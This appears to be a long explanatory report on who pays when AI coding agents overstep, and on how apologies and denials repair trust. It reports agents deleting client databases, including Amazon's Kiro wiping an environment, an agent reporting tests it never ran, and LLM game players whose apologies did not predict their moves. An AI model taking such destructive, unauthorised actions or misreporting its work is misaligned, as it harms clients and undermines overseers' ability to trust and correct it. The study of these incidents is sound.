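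Delta had chosen to install Falcon, but its complaint said CrowdStrike had installed the update on Delta's computers "without its knowledge or consent", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that Delta also alleged CrowdStrike had put an unauthorised back door into its systems. CrowdStrike replied that the subscription agreement allowed it to enter and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*.

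In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let most of Delta's case against CrowdStrike continue. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Delta may try to prove gross negligence. Delta can also pursue its claim of computer trespass and a narrower version of its claim that CrowdStrike fraudulently promised not to install a back door. The case no longer includes claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission, according to Jones, who reported on the ruling for The Register.

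Ellerbe's decision, which appears to be the latest major ruling in Delta's own suit, established only that Delta's allegations, if true, would support its claims. It did not decide whether the contract caps the damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told The Register that he expected any award to be in the single-digit millions. If he is right, Delta would recover less than 2% of its net loss. CrowdStrike also sued to limit its liability under the service agreement, according to the encyclopedia entry *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*.

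Like PocketOS, Delta was caught between its vendor and its customers. A judge ruled that the airline must face a class action by passengers who say it wrongly refused them full refunds. But CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court in Texas had dismissed passengers' class action against the company because federal airline law overrides such claims. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, affirmed a judgment for CrowdStrike in an appeal from the same Texas court. Airline law wouldn't block claims by the physiotherapy clinics.

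A client suing over an agent's overstep could argue, as Delta did, that it hadn't permitted the action. The vendor would say the client authorised the agent by giving it a password, and the client would reply that its instructions ruled out the deletion. An explicit freeze might make the client's argument stronger than Delta's, because CrowdStrike says Delta's contract permitted updates.

Gross negligence could be harder to prove against an agent's vendor. Ellerbe relied on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. An agent that oversteps in one run out of a thousand would get through a hundred tests without an overstep about 90% of the time, so a vendor could test fairly carefully and still miss the problem. A client would have a better case if it could show that the vendor already knew of similar oversteps and kept advertising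 the safeguard.

### Insurance

A client can insure against some of what its vendor won't pay, but the insurer may also contest the claim. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer has denied that it owes United Airlines anything for the 2024 outage. The insurer told a federal court in Illinois that third parties had already fully compensated United for the losses it claimed. If courts accept this kind of argument, a payment from the vendor may reduce what the insurer owes the client.

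An insurance policy written with hackers in mind may also not clearly cover an agent's overstep. The booking firm's agent used a valid password that an employee had given it, so an insurer could argue that nobody broke in. A policy that excludes losses caused by AI would not cover the firm even if the deletion was an accident. A policy written for agents could avoid both problems, but the firm would need to check whether it covers an agent that disobeys instructions or only one that makes mistakes while following them.

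Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and professional insurance against the new European directive, paying attention to exclusions and data loss. The advice is mainly for companies that might have to pay injured people, which could include a client that sells software containing an agent. After paying a claim, a client's insurer can often pursue the vendor for the money, but it usually has only the client's own rights, so the cap on the vendor's liability also limits what the insurer can claim.

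### Who should pay?

The case for making vendors pay more is that they are best able to prevent their agents from overstepping. A vendor sees how its agent fails across all its clients and can fix a safeguard once for everyone, while a client can't inspect the model or rewrite the software around it. Capping a vendor's liability also weakens its financial reason to make those fixes.

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 clients, each paying $120,000 a year and each with a 1% chance per year of a deletion that causes $2 million in losses. The vendor's contracts cap its liability to each client at one year's fees. In an average year, ten clients lose $20 million between them, of which the vendor pays at most $1.2 million. A safeguard that halved the number of deletions would prevent $10 million in losses a year. At a cost of $5 million, it would be worth building, but it would reduce the vendor's own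 payments by at most $600,000 a year. The vendor would therefore have a financial reason to build it only if it expected the deletions to lose it a lot of business.

The case for leaving the loss with clients is that they control the permissions and the backups. They also know what their data is worth, whereas a vendor charges the same whether its agent works on a hobby project or a hospital's records. Suppose one of the 1,000 clients could spend $5,000 a year on a separate backup that would cut its loss from $2 million to $100,000. At a 1% risk, the backup would save $19,000 a year on average. If the vendor had to reimburse every loss in full, most of that saving would go to the vendor, and the client would have less reason to pay for the backup. Careful clients would also pay higher fees to cover careless ones.

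Vendors also argue for caps because one failure could harm many clients at once. A single faulty update could make a vendor's agent delete data for hundreds of clients, much as one CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers. If each of the vendor's 1,000 clients lost $2 million, then without a cap the vendor would owe $2 billion on annual revenue of $120 million. It would go bankrupt, and most clients would recover little of what they were owed.

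These arguments support some limit on what vendors owe, but not one that ignores the cause of the loss. A fairer contract might make the vendor pay substantially more when its agent breaks through a safeguard the vendor advertised, and leave the client with any loss that an ordinary backup would have prevented. The mock jurors in the data-loss case put 41% of the fault on the victim, far below the 94% that the client bears in the $2 million example. However, they judged the user separately from the victim, and a client is often both.

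### What a cap tells the client

Before anything goes wrong, a client learns little about a vendor from its liability cap, because good and bad vendors both use caps. Suppose, with invented rates, that 95% of honest vendors and 99% of dishonest ones cap their liability. A client that was 90% sure its vendor was honest would be 89.6% sure after reading the clause. Vendors present caps as a condition of doing business. Anthropic calls its limits "an essential basis of the bargain", and Anysphere tells online customers that it wouldn't offer the service on these terms without them.

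After a deletion, the client may read the liability cap differently. A vendor that advertises safeguards seems confident in them, but its terms place nearly all the risk of their failure on the client. A client that discovers this only after losing its data could conclude that the vendor never believed its own claims. That would turn a competence violation into an integrity violation. A large client that negotiated the cap has less reason to feel deceived, since it knew what it was accepting and perhaps got a lower price in return.

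A client probably learns more about a vendor from how it uses a liability cap than from the clause itself. The cap limits what the vendor must pay, but the vendor can choose to pay more. A vendor that is plainly at fault and offers $1,200 for a ruined business keeps to the letter of the contract, but it shows how little it will do for the client beyond what the contract requires. Given what Harmon and colleagues found about letter and spirit, a vendor may lose less trust by insisting on a cap than by breaking a written promise, but their experiments didn't test liability caps.

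A vendor could show confidence in its agent by offering a higher liability cap at renewal. Raising the cap from $120,000 to $2 million would add up to $1.88 million to what the vendor owes for each deletion. If its agent causes a loss of at least $2 million for one client in a thousand each year, the vendor would expect to pay an extra $1,880 per client per year. At one client in a hundred, it would expect to pay an extra $18,800. Because the offer costs less for a vendor with a reliable agent, it is better evidence of reliability than an assurance that costs nothing. It is worth much less from a vendor that has neither $2 million nor an insurer willing to pay it.

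## When do apology and denial repair trust in people and companies?

After an agent oversteps, the vendor usually has to respond to the client long before they renegotiate a contract. It can apologise, deny the accusation, blame someone else or decline to comment. Researchers have compared these responses in experiments, several of which used the same fictional job applicant.

### The accountant's tax return

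Early studies gave conflicting results on whether apology or denial works better. Bottom and colleagues (2002) found that an apology could restore cooperation better than a denial after one party had exploited the other. But when Sigal and colleagues (1988) showed people a staged debate in which one politician accused another of sexual or financial misconduct, the accused politician won more votes by denying it. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, proposed that the better response depends on whether the accusation concerns competence or integrity.

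Two hundred students each played a manager who was hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video in which a recruiter told an applicant that, according to her previous firm, she had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version the firm said she had not known the tax rules well enough, and in the other it said she had done it on purpose. The recruiter had only hearsay as evidence. The applicant then either apologised, took responsibility and promised that it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics. The students rated her on seven-point scales.

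When the accusation was incompetence, the students rated her integrity higher if she apologised (5.32) than if she denied it (4.27). When the accusation was deliberate misfiling, they rated her integrity much higher if she denied it (4.39) than if she apologised (2.73). Their likelihood of hiring her was also higher if she apologised for incompetence (4.56, against 4.22 for denial) or denied deliberate misfiling (4.45, against 3.57 for apology). Her response made no reliable difference to how competent she seemed.

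Kim and colleagues explain this by noting that an apology both admits guilt and promises to do better. They use Reeder and Brewer's theory to predict which message matters more. After a mistake, the admission does little harm to trust and people may believe the promise, but after a dishonest act, the admission does great harm and the promise hardly helps. A denial makes no promise, but it leaves open the possibility that the accused is innocent.

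*How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022), a review of four decades of research, defines trust repair as any increase above the level just after the breach, and complete repair as a return to the level before it. A pilot study with 71 other students provides rough estimates of both levels. Their likelihood of hiring the applicant fell from 5.28 to 3.26 after an accusation of incompetence, and from 4.84 to 2.00 after an accusation of deliberate misfiling. Measured against these drops, an apology for incompetence recovered about 64% of the loss and a denial about 48%. For deliberate misfiling, an apology recovered about 55% and a denial about 86%. All four responses repaired some trust, but none repaired it completely. The 86% partly reflects students who believed the denial and so had nothing to forgive.

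### When the truth comes out

In a second experiment, 444 students watched the same interviews and then read a ruling by the state accountancy board, which found the applicant either guilty or innocent.

| Accusation | Ruling | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
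| Deliberate misfiling | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Incompetence | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Deliberate misfiling | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

An applicant who falsely denied making a mistake on a tax return received an integrity rating of 2.62, about the same as one who had misfiled the return on purpose. Her denial had turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. The guilty ruling used the word "malfeasance" in both the mistaken and the deliberate versions, which may have made the mistake sound deliberate, but students who had seen her apologise read the same ruling and still rated her integrity at 4.60.

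Falsely denying deliberate misfiling did not further lower the applicant's integrity rating, which was already very low. Kim and colleagues conclude that people punish this kind of lie too lightly, and that managers may need to create stronger incentives for honesty. However, the students were much less likely to hire a guilty applicant who had lied (2.82) than one who had confessed (4.07).

Combining the hiring ratings from the two experiments gives a rough estimate of when a guilty applicant gains by lying. If *p* is the probability that the truth comes out, denying deliberate misfiling gives an expected rating of 4.45 − 1.63*p*, and apologising for it gives 3.57 + 0.50*p*. Denial is better only if *p* is below about 0.41. After a mistake, apology is better at every value of *p*. The threshold is rough because it mixes two groups of students. The board also let the guilty applicant keep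 her licence, which may have reassured the students.

### Taking all the blame or sharing it

An apology can also include an excuse. In *When More Blame is Better than Less* (2006), Kim, Dirks and colleagues showed 189 students similar interviews in which the applicant always apologised but blamed the error on either herself or outside causes. Blaming herself repaired more trust after a competence violation, while blaming outside causes repaired more after an integrity violation. The researchers note that people are least likely to believe an excuse after an integrity violation, when the offender most needs one, but suggest that being seen as dishonest is so damaging that even a doubtful excuse may be worth making.

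Roy Lewicki, who studies negotiation and trust, also found that acknowledging responsibility matters. It was the most important of the six parts of an apology he examined, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements*. In one of his experiments, 333 adults read about a job applicant who apologised for an incorrect tax return.

If the client sees the deletion as a mistake, the booking firm's vendor is likely to repair more trust by accepting all the blame than by apologizing but adding that the engineer's password gave access to too much, even if that is true. A real client may react even worse to this excuse than the students did, because the vendor would be blaming the client's own employee, while the students had no part in the tax error.

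### Declining to comment

Accused companies often neither confirm nor deny the accusation. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) added this response to the applicant's interview and showed the interview to 102 business students. The applicant said the details should stay between her and her former firm.

A second study, with 241 students in Singapore, used news reports about a fictional chief executive. He had asked employees to accept an average pay cut of 10% and promised to give up stock worth about 10% of his own pay. Anonymous sources then said he had received the stock anyway, because his contract did not allow the company to take it back. In one version he had known about this contract term when he made the promise, and in the other he hadn't. When he declined to comment, he cited legal issues.

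The table shows how much integrity the students thought the accused person had.

| Accused person | Violation | Apology | Denial | No comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | Competence | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Job applicant | Integrity | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Chief executive | Competence | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| Chief executive | Integrity | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

After a competence violation, declining to comment repaired trust no better than denial and clearly less well than apology. The results were less consistent after an integrity violation. The applicant's silence repaired trust better than an apology but less well than a denial, while the effect of the chief executive's silence was not reliably different from that of his denial.

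Ferrin and colleagues draw on research by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who found that people tend to believe a claim as soon as they understand it and reject it only afterwards, if they have the attention and a reason to do so. A refusal to comment gives them no reason to reject the claim. The Singapore students considered the chief executive's silence fairly legitimate, with a median of 4.33 on a seven-point scale, but they did not suspend judgement as he had asked. A client may understand why a vendor's lawyers want it to say nothing and still believe the vendor is at fault.

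### A company accused of bribery

All of these experiments asked people to judge an individual. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) tested trust in a company. In the study, 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read two newspaper articles about Renergi, a fictional Swedish energy firm whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials on the company's instructions.

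In the version with weak evidence, investigators were still at work and the supposed recipients denied taking money. In the version with strong evidence, hidden-camera footage showed an Indian official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. In the second article, dated two days later, Renergi either admitted the bribery and apologised or dismissed the allegations as "groundless".

| Evidence | Response | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity | Willingness to trust |
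|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Apology | 3.19 | 2.91 | 2.44 | 2.42 |
| Weak | Denial | 4.06 | 3.22 | 3.59 | 3.14 |
| Strong | Apology | 3.71 | 2.79 | 2.43 | 2.46 |
| Strong | Denial | 3.70 | 3.11 | 3.16 | 2.61 |

When the evidence was weak, denial did better than apology on all four measures. The researchers had expected the footage to reverse this, but denial still did better on integrity and benevolence, and about as well as apology on the other two.

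The footage may not have been damning enough. Students rated the strength of the evidence at 4.84 out of 7, which left many of them room for doubt. Fuoli and colleagues also suggest that Swedes may have found it hard to believe that a Swedish company paid bribes, because their country is one of the least corrupt in the world. Nobody rated Renergi before the scandal or between the accusation and the reply, so the experiment compares the two responses but doesn't show whether either repaired trust. Even the best combination left willingness to trust at 3.14, below the middle of the scale.

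### Why other studies favoured apology

Fuoli and colleagues list six earlier experiments on corporate crises that found apology protected a company's image better than denial, and two that found no difference. Most of these crises were accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, which people probably saw as competence violations. If so, the results agree with those for the job applicant.

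Some of the earlier experiments also compared statements that differed in more than whether the company apologised or denied. In one by Bradford and Garrett (1995), the apologising company offered to pay the victims' medical bills, while the denial was shorter and less sympathetic. The apology may have done better because of the offer to pay. Other experiments combined denial with blaming somebody else.

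*An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery*, a study of companies and their customers, compared six ways to restore trust after competence and integrity violations and found apology and denial the most effective. The case for apologising after a mistake is fairly strong, because it holds for the applicant, the chief executive and most of the corporate accidents. The evidence for denying dishonesty comes mainly from scenarios in which the accusation was unproven and participants answered within minutes.

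The little evidence about longer periods is contradictory. Gillespie and colleagues followed one company after a serious failure and concluded that openness helped in the long run. But Bottom and colleagues found that when the parties had dealt with each other for longer, denial could restore cooperation better than an admission. A business client may stay with a vendor for years, so the vendor should care about more than the client's reaction on the day of the statement.

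### What can a vendor credibly deny?

The booking firm's vendor could hardly deny that its agent deleted the database. The infrastructure host's log would probably show when the command arrived and which password it used, and the client might have a copy of the agent's session. If the vendor denied the deletion and the logs contradicted it, the client would have caught the vendor in a lie about what might have been an honest mistake. In the second accountant experiment, among applicants guilty of a competence violation, those who denied it were trusted least.

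Logs show much less about what the vendor's staff knew. If staff had seen the safeguard fail in testing, the evidence would be in test reports and internal messages, which the client can't normally read. So the vendor could deny having known about the fault, even falsely, with less risk of being caught. A cautious client would ask for the test reports before accepting a denial.

An honest vendor could apologise for the deletion and also deny having misled anyone about the safeguard. This would address trust in both its competence and its integrity. Addressing both matters because the buyers studied by Eckerd and colleagues lost trust in a supplier's integrity even after a competence violation. None of the experiments above tested this combination, so it is unclear whether the apology would weaken the denial.

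The vendor may also have to respond before it knows whether its agent, the host or the client's engineer caused the loss. The accountant experiment suggests that apologising for a mistake before the facts are known is fairly safe. When the board cleared the applicant of incompetence, students were almost as likely to hire her if she had apologised (5.20) as if she had denied it (5.31). When it cleared her of deliberate misconduct, they were much less likely to hire her if she had apologised (4.38) than if she had denied it (5.67).

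### When an apology becomes evidence

A vendor's lawyers may object to any apology. Fuoli and colleagues note that opponents can use an apology in a lawsuit against the company, and Ferrin and colleagues observe that legal advisers often tell clients accused of misconduct to stay silent. Silence may help the company win the case, but the company can lose the relationship and its reputation with others as a result.

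A liability cap reduces the legal risk of apologising to a client. If the booking firm's contract limits its claim to $1,200, admitting an ordinary mistake can add at most that much to what the vendor owes the firm. The risk is greater if the contract lifts the cap for gross negligence, as Anysphere's business agreement does, and the admission helps to prove it. "Our agent deleted your records, and we are responsible" is therefore safer for the vendor than "we knew the safeguard was broken". The cap doesn't bind the clinics, which could try to use either statement in their own claims.

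Under the contract, a vendor therefore risks the least liability when it apologises for a mistake, which is also when apology helped most in the experiments. A vendor that misled its client has both legal and reputational reasons to keep quiet about it.

### Amazon's reply about Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had interrupted a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, for 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, and called the outages involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

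In a public reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The company had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. An engineer may have given the agent too much access, and the agent may then have used it badly. Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. That is true of the permissions, but it doesn't explain why the agent decided that deletion was the best course.

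The Decoder reports that several employees had also told the newspaper about a second incident, involving a different Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial therefore covered only whether AWS was affected, and a reader who took it to mean that no second incident had happened could feel misled. Amazon's employees could also compare its public statements with internal records, since the company had reportedly circulated a postmortem of the December outage.

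Amazon made the agent and owned the damaged system, so the "user" it blamed was one of its own employees. Blaming the user protected the product but did some damage to AWS's reputation for running its systems well. Amazon also sells Kiro by subscription, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A company considering a subscription might conclude that, after a similar deletion in its own systems, Amazon would blame the permissions the company had set. If the company saw the outage as a competence violation, the accountant experiments suggest that a fuller admission would have reassured it more. No published data show how Kiro's customers reacted.

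The AWS commentator Corey Quinn was unimpressed, writing in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that the company had moved from "informing" to "coping". By then Amazon had published a second rebuttal, on 11 March, about outages on its shopping site. Amazon said that only one of these incidents involved AI tools and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". But it also said that an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

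## Do apologies work when a machine caused the breach?

An AI agent can apologise for its own overstep. Replit's agent wrote an apology letter when Jason Lemkin told it to, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database confessed when Jer Crane asked for an explanation. Such apologies require nothing from the vendor, and they arrive before anyone there has read the logs. The experiments with the accountant and the energy firm are weak evidence of how clients will respond to them, because the apologies in those experiments came from a person or a company.

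Robotics researchers have tested apologies by machines for years, with mixed results. Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), reviewed seven studies of apologies by robots. The apology repaired trust in three studies, made no detectable difference in three, and lowered people's opinion of the robot's performance in one. Work before 2025 mostly used robots or simple advisers, not agents that act in a company's systems, but it explains some of the disagreement.

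### When people have seen the machine do it

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don't Believe You* (2019), had 82 people play a shooting game on tablets against a small humanoid robot named Echo. Players occasionally received a bonus, which they could use either to score extra points or to freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Echo promised not to freeze the participant, then did so in the third round. With half the participants, it made this look like an accident, exclaiming, "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" With the others, it sounded pleased and said, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

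In the next round the participant received the bonus and had a chance to retaliate. The table shows how many froze Echo's ship.

| How the breach looked | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | 14% | 29% |
| Deliberate | 30% | 60% |

People retaliated less after an apology, even when Echo seemed to have broken its promise on purpose. In the accountant experiment, by contrast, denial worked better than an apology after a deliberate act. A likely reason is that the accountant's accuser had only hearsay, while Echo's opponents had watched it freeze their ship and heard it celebrate.

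In the questionnaire after the game, participants who saw a slip trusted Echo more if it had apologised (3.54 on a seven-point scale) than if it had denied the slip (2.73). Among those who saw a deliberate act, trust was slightly higher after a denial, as in the accountant experiment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Sebo and colleagues suggest that the answers differed from behaviour in the game because people retaliated on impulse but filled in the questionnaire after more thought. Each group had only 20 or 21 people, and even the gap between 30% and 60% falls just short of statistical significance.

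Denial also did badly when it came from an AI adviser. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, asked 300 people to judge an AI's identifications of shapes or animals. Half the items were familiar, such as a circle or a horse, so participants could see when the AI got them wrong. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Before the third phase, it showed one of four messages or none.

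People who read a denial trusted the AI least, and their trust stayed close to its level just after the errors. Several participants thought the AI was trying to deceive them. One asked, "Who is to blame if not it?!"

### Regret or a technical fix

The most effective of the four messages was an announcement that the model behind the AI's decisions had been updated. Afterwards, participants trusted the AI more than they had before the errors. Compared with no message, the announcement raised trust by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale in both tasks.

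An apology did much less. It beat denial by 0.55 points in the shape task and 0.60 in the animal task, but denial had done worse than no message. Subtracting the published differences puts the apology only about 0.3 points above no message, and Pareek and colleagues don't report that gap as significant. A promise to do better worked about as well as no message.

The update was fictional. The "AI" was a script that made the same number of mistakes in the last phase whatever message it had shown, so participants were rewarding a claim they could not check. A vendor that announces a new model after a deletion may benefit in the same way. Unlike the participants, its client can test the claim by giving the agent the same task again in a copy of the system.

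Explaining their reactions to the apology, some participants said the AI had shown regret and deserved a second chance, while another wrote, "AI doesn't have feelings to apologise so it didn't influence my trust." If people disagree this much about what a machine can feel, the average effect of an apology will depend on who takes part in the experiment.

### After the third mistake

Esterwood and Robert tested repeated failures in a virtual warehouse. A robot fetched ten boxes while the participant checked their serial numbers, and three of the boxes were wrong. After each mistake the robot apologised, denied the error, explained it, promised to do better or stayed silent. In the 2022 experiment, with 100 people, how well these responses worked depended partly on whether the participant liked the idea of working with robots. This attitude mattered most after the second mistake, and it made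 more difference to promises than to the other responses.

In a later study by the same researchers, 240 people worked with a robot that also made three mistakes. None of the four spoken responses fully repaired the robot's trustworthiness by the end, according to *Robot*, a University of Michigan press release. They may have repaired some of it. Esterwood concluded that a robot should master a new task before anyone tries to repair trust in it, because otherwise it may lose that trust for good.

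In another experiment, 400 people rated how much the robot could feel and how far it could plan and act on purpose, then did the warehouse task. Apologies and denials worked better on people who believed the robot could feel, and kept working on them after repeated mistakes. Believing that the robot could plan made no reliable difference. This may partly explain why the same words repair trust in one sample and not in another.

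Repetition matters for a client because an agent may do hundreds of tasks a week. If it apologises for the same kind of error three times in one week, the client will reasonably conclude that the apologies don't change anything. The engineers at the booking firm may conclude this sooner than these participants did, since they know the same program produced both the error and the apology.

### "I made a mistake" or "I made a choice"

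An agent's apology often includes an explanation, and what it explains can matter more than the apology itself. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues sent 44 students, most of them Dutch, on two simulated military missions. A guide with an explosives sensor led the way. The guide was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the others, and in both cases an experimenter in the next room controlled it.

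On each mission a bomb went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. On one mission the guide then admitted it had advised the student wrongly, adding, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The students rated the guide on five-point scales for the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model.

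| Explanation | Quality | Before the blast | After the blast | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the guide blamed an error, all three ratings rose. Benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, but ability regained only 0.6 of the 1.6 points it had lost. After the guide described a choice, only ability improved, and the students rated the guide even less benevolent than they had just after the blast. The students reacted similarly to the human and robot guides.

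Every guide gave an explanation, so some of the trust could have recovered because the students walked on for a while without another explosion. That can't explain why trust recovered more after one explanation than the other. The students' trust also had little visible effect on their willingness to take the guide on another mission. Neither the explanation nor the type of guide reliably changed that willingness, though 44 people may be too few to detect a modest effect.

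These results create an awkward incentive when an agent caused the breach. "I confused two databases" describes an error, while "I deleted the database because that was the quickest way to clear the duplicates" describes a choice. The first should repair more trust, whether or not it is true. A vendor could therefore regain trust by adjusting its agent to describe every overstep as a mistake, without making the agent any safer. Because an agent's account of its own reasons is unreliable anyway, the client would do better to look at the commands it issued and what it had read beforehand.

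People seem to like explanations from chatbots as well. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user called Alice pointed it out. Participants compared apologies in pairs and chose one from each pair. A rote apology was little more than "I'm sorry", an explanatory one described how the mistake happened, and an empathic one focused on its effect on Alice.

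Participants generally preferred the explanatory apology. They favoured the empathic one when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because she was a woman, and had no clear preference when it had invented an academic reference. The invented reference is the closest case to an agent that reports tests it never ran, so a vendor can't count on any particular wording to make up for a false report.

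However, the experiment measured which apology people preferred for Alice, not whether they trusted the chatbot. In every version, the chatbot went on to correct the mistake and the conversation ended with Alice satisfied, so people were judging the wording of apologies for a problem that had been fixed.

TU Dortmund, a German university, reports an experiment that did measure behavior. After a simulated failure, 261 people received either a human-like response, such as an apology or a follow-up question, or a technical explanation of the system's output. The two approaches restored stated trust about equally, but people who received an explanation kept using the system significantly more. If business clients react similarly, a vendor that only surveys them about trust could miss a difference in usage that affects its revenue.

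### What counts as an outside cause?

In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small online study of 37 people, participants considered AI agents more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents accepted the blame and apologised sincerely than when they shifted the blame to others.

In Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* (2021), 193 people played an investment game with advice from an AI. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, an agent that seemed human restored more trust when it blamed itself, while one that seemed like a machine restored more when it blamed outside factors. Perhaps people expect a person to accept blame but understand that a tool can receive bad data. A coding agent could seem human because it apologises fluently, or machine-like because it does so in a plain text window.

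Turel and Cui (2026) compared apologies by AI and human advisers and examined how much people relied on the advice afterwards. OwnYourAI's summary of what appears to be this work describes one apology that blamed the AI's own limits, such as image features it didn't yet support, and another that blamed the information fed into the AI, which hadn't included similar images.

The second explanation names a cause outside the program, but to a client the training data is part of the product, because the vendor or its model supplier chose it. Both apologies would therefore put the fault on the vendor's side of the contract. The causes outside the vendor are the infrastructure host and the client's own staff.

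### Does an agent's apology predict what it will do next?

Some philosophers would say an agent can't apologise at all. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots produce apologies because they echo what people say, and that they probably lack the linguistic and moral agency an apology requires. Ashktorab and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a complete apology. An agent can manage some, such as stating what happened, but has more trouble with others, such as accepting blame, feeling sorrow and committing itself to reform. A promise made in one session may not affect the next unless the vendor has built a way to carry it over.

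A client could accept all this and still find the apology useful. A fuel gauge has no intentions, but drivers rely on it because its reading falls as the tank empties. An agent's apology would be similarly informative if agents that apologised were less likely to repeat the breach than agents that didn't.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with four language models. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received no points and the other received 10. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

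Each model played against a copy of itself. The researchers told both agents how the previous round had supposedly ended, then let each send an apology of up to 30 words. Both agents saw the messages before choosing their next moves. The table shows how often an agent cooperated after a round in which both had defected.

| Model | After apologising | After not apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 51% |
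| Mistral Large 3 | 49% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | Too few cases |

An apology was a good sign when it came from Claude but a bad sign when it came from Mistral. GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved best, but they apologised nearly every time, so their apologies revealed almost nothing. A client could learn that they were likely to cooperate only from their record. If the booking firm doesn't know which model its vendor rents, it can't tell whether an apology should reassure or worry it.

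Even the same model's apologies could mean different things. When Claude had cooperated and the other agent had defected, Claude was less likely to cooperate next if it apologised (48% of the time) than if it didn't (68%). Mistral sometimes used the same sentence whether it had exploited the other agent or been exploited: "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation." Some of Claude's messages proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. Ufeoshi and colleagues don't treat such messages as proof of deceit, since the model may have misread the game or chosen its move inconsistently.

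### Adding a cost

An agent can apologise without giving anything up, so an apology that involves a sacrifice might be more informative. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite research by Ohtsubo and Watanabe, who found that people consider such an apology more sincere. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other agent's penalty points. The next table covers rounds in which that agent had defected while the other had cooperated.

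| Model | Apologies with compensation | Cooperated after compensating | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

Agents that paid compensation did not always cooperate afterwards. Mistral paid every time but later defected in 12 of the 30 games. When Claude paid, both agents cooperated in 21% of games, compared with 56% when it apologised without paying.

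Compensation from Gemini may have mattered more to the agent that received it than to Gemini. Gemini cooperated after every apology, paid or unpaid. The other agent cooperated in all eight games where Gemini paid but defected in 18 of the 22 where it didn't. The agents decided for themselves when to pay, so the payment may not have caused the difference.

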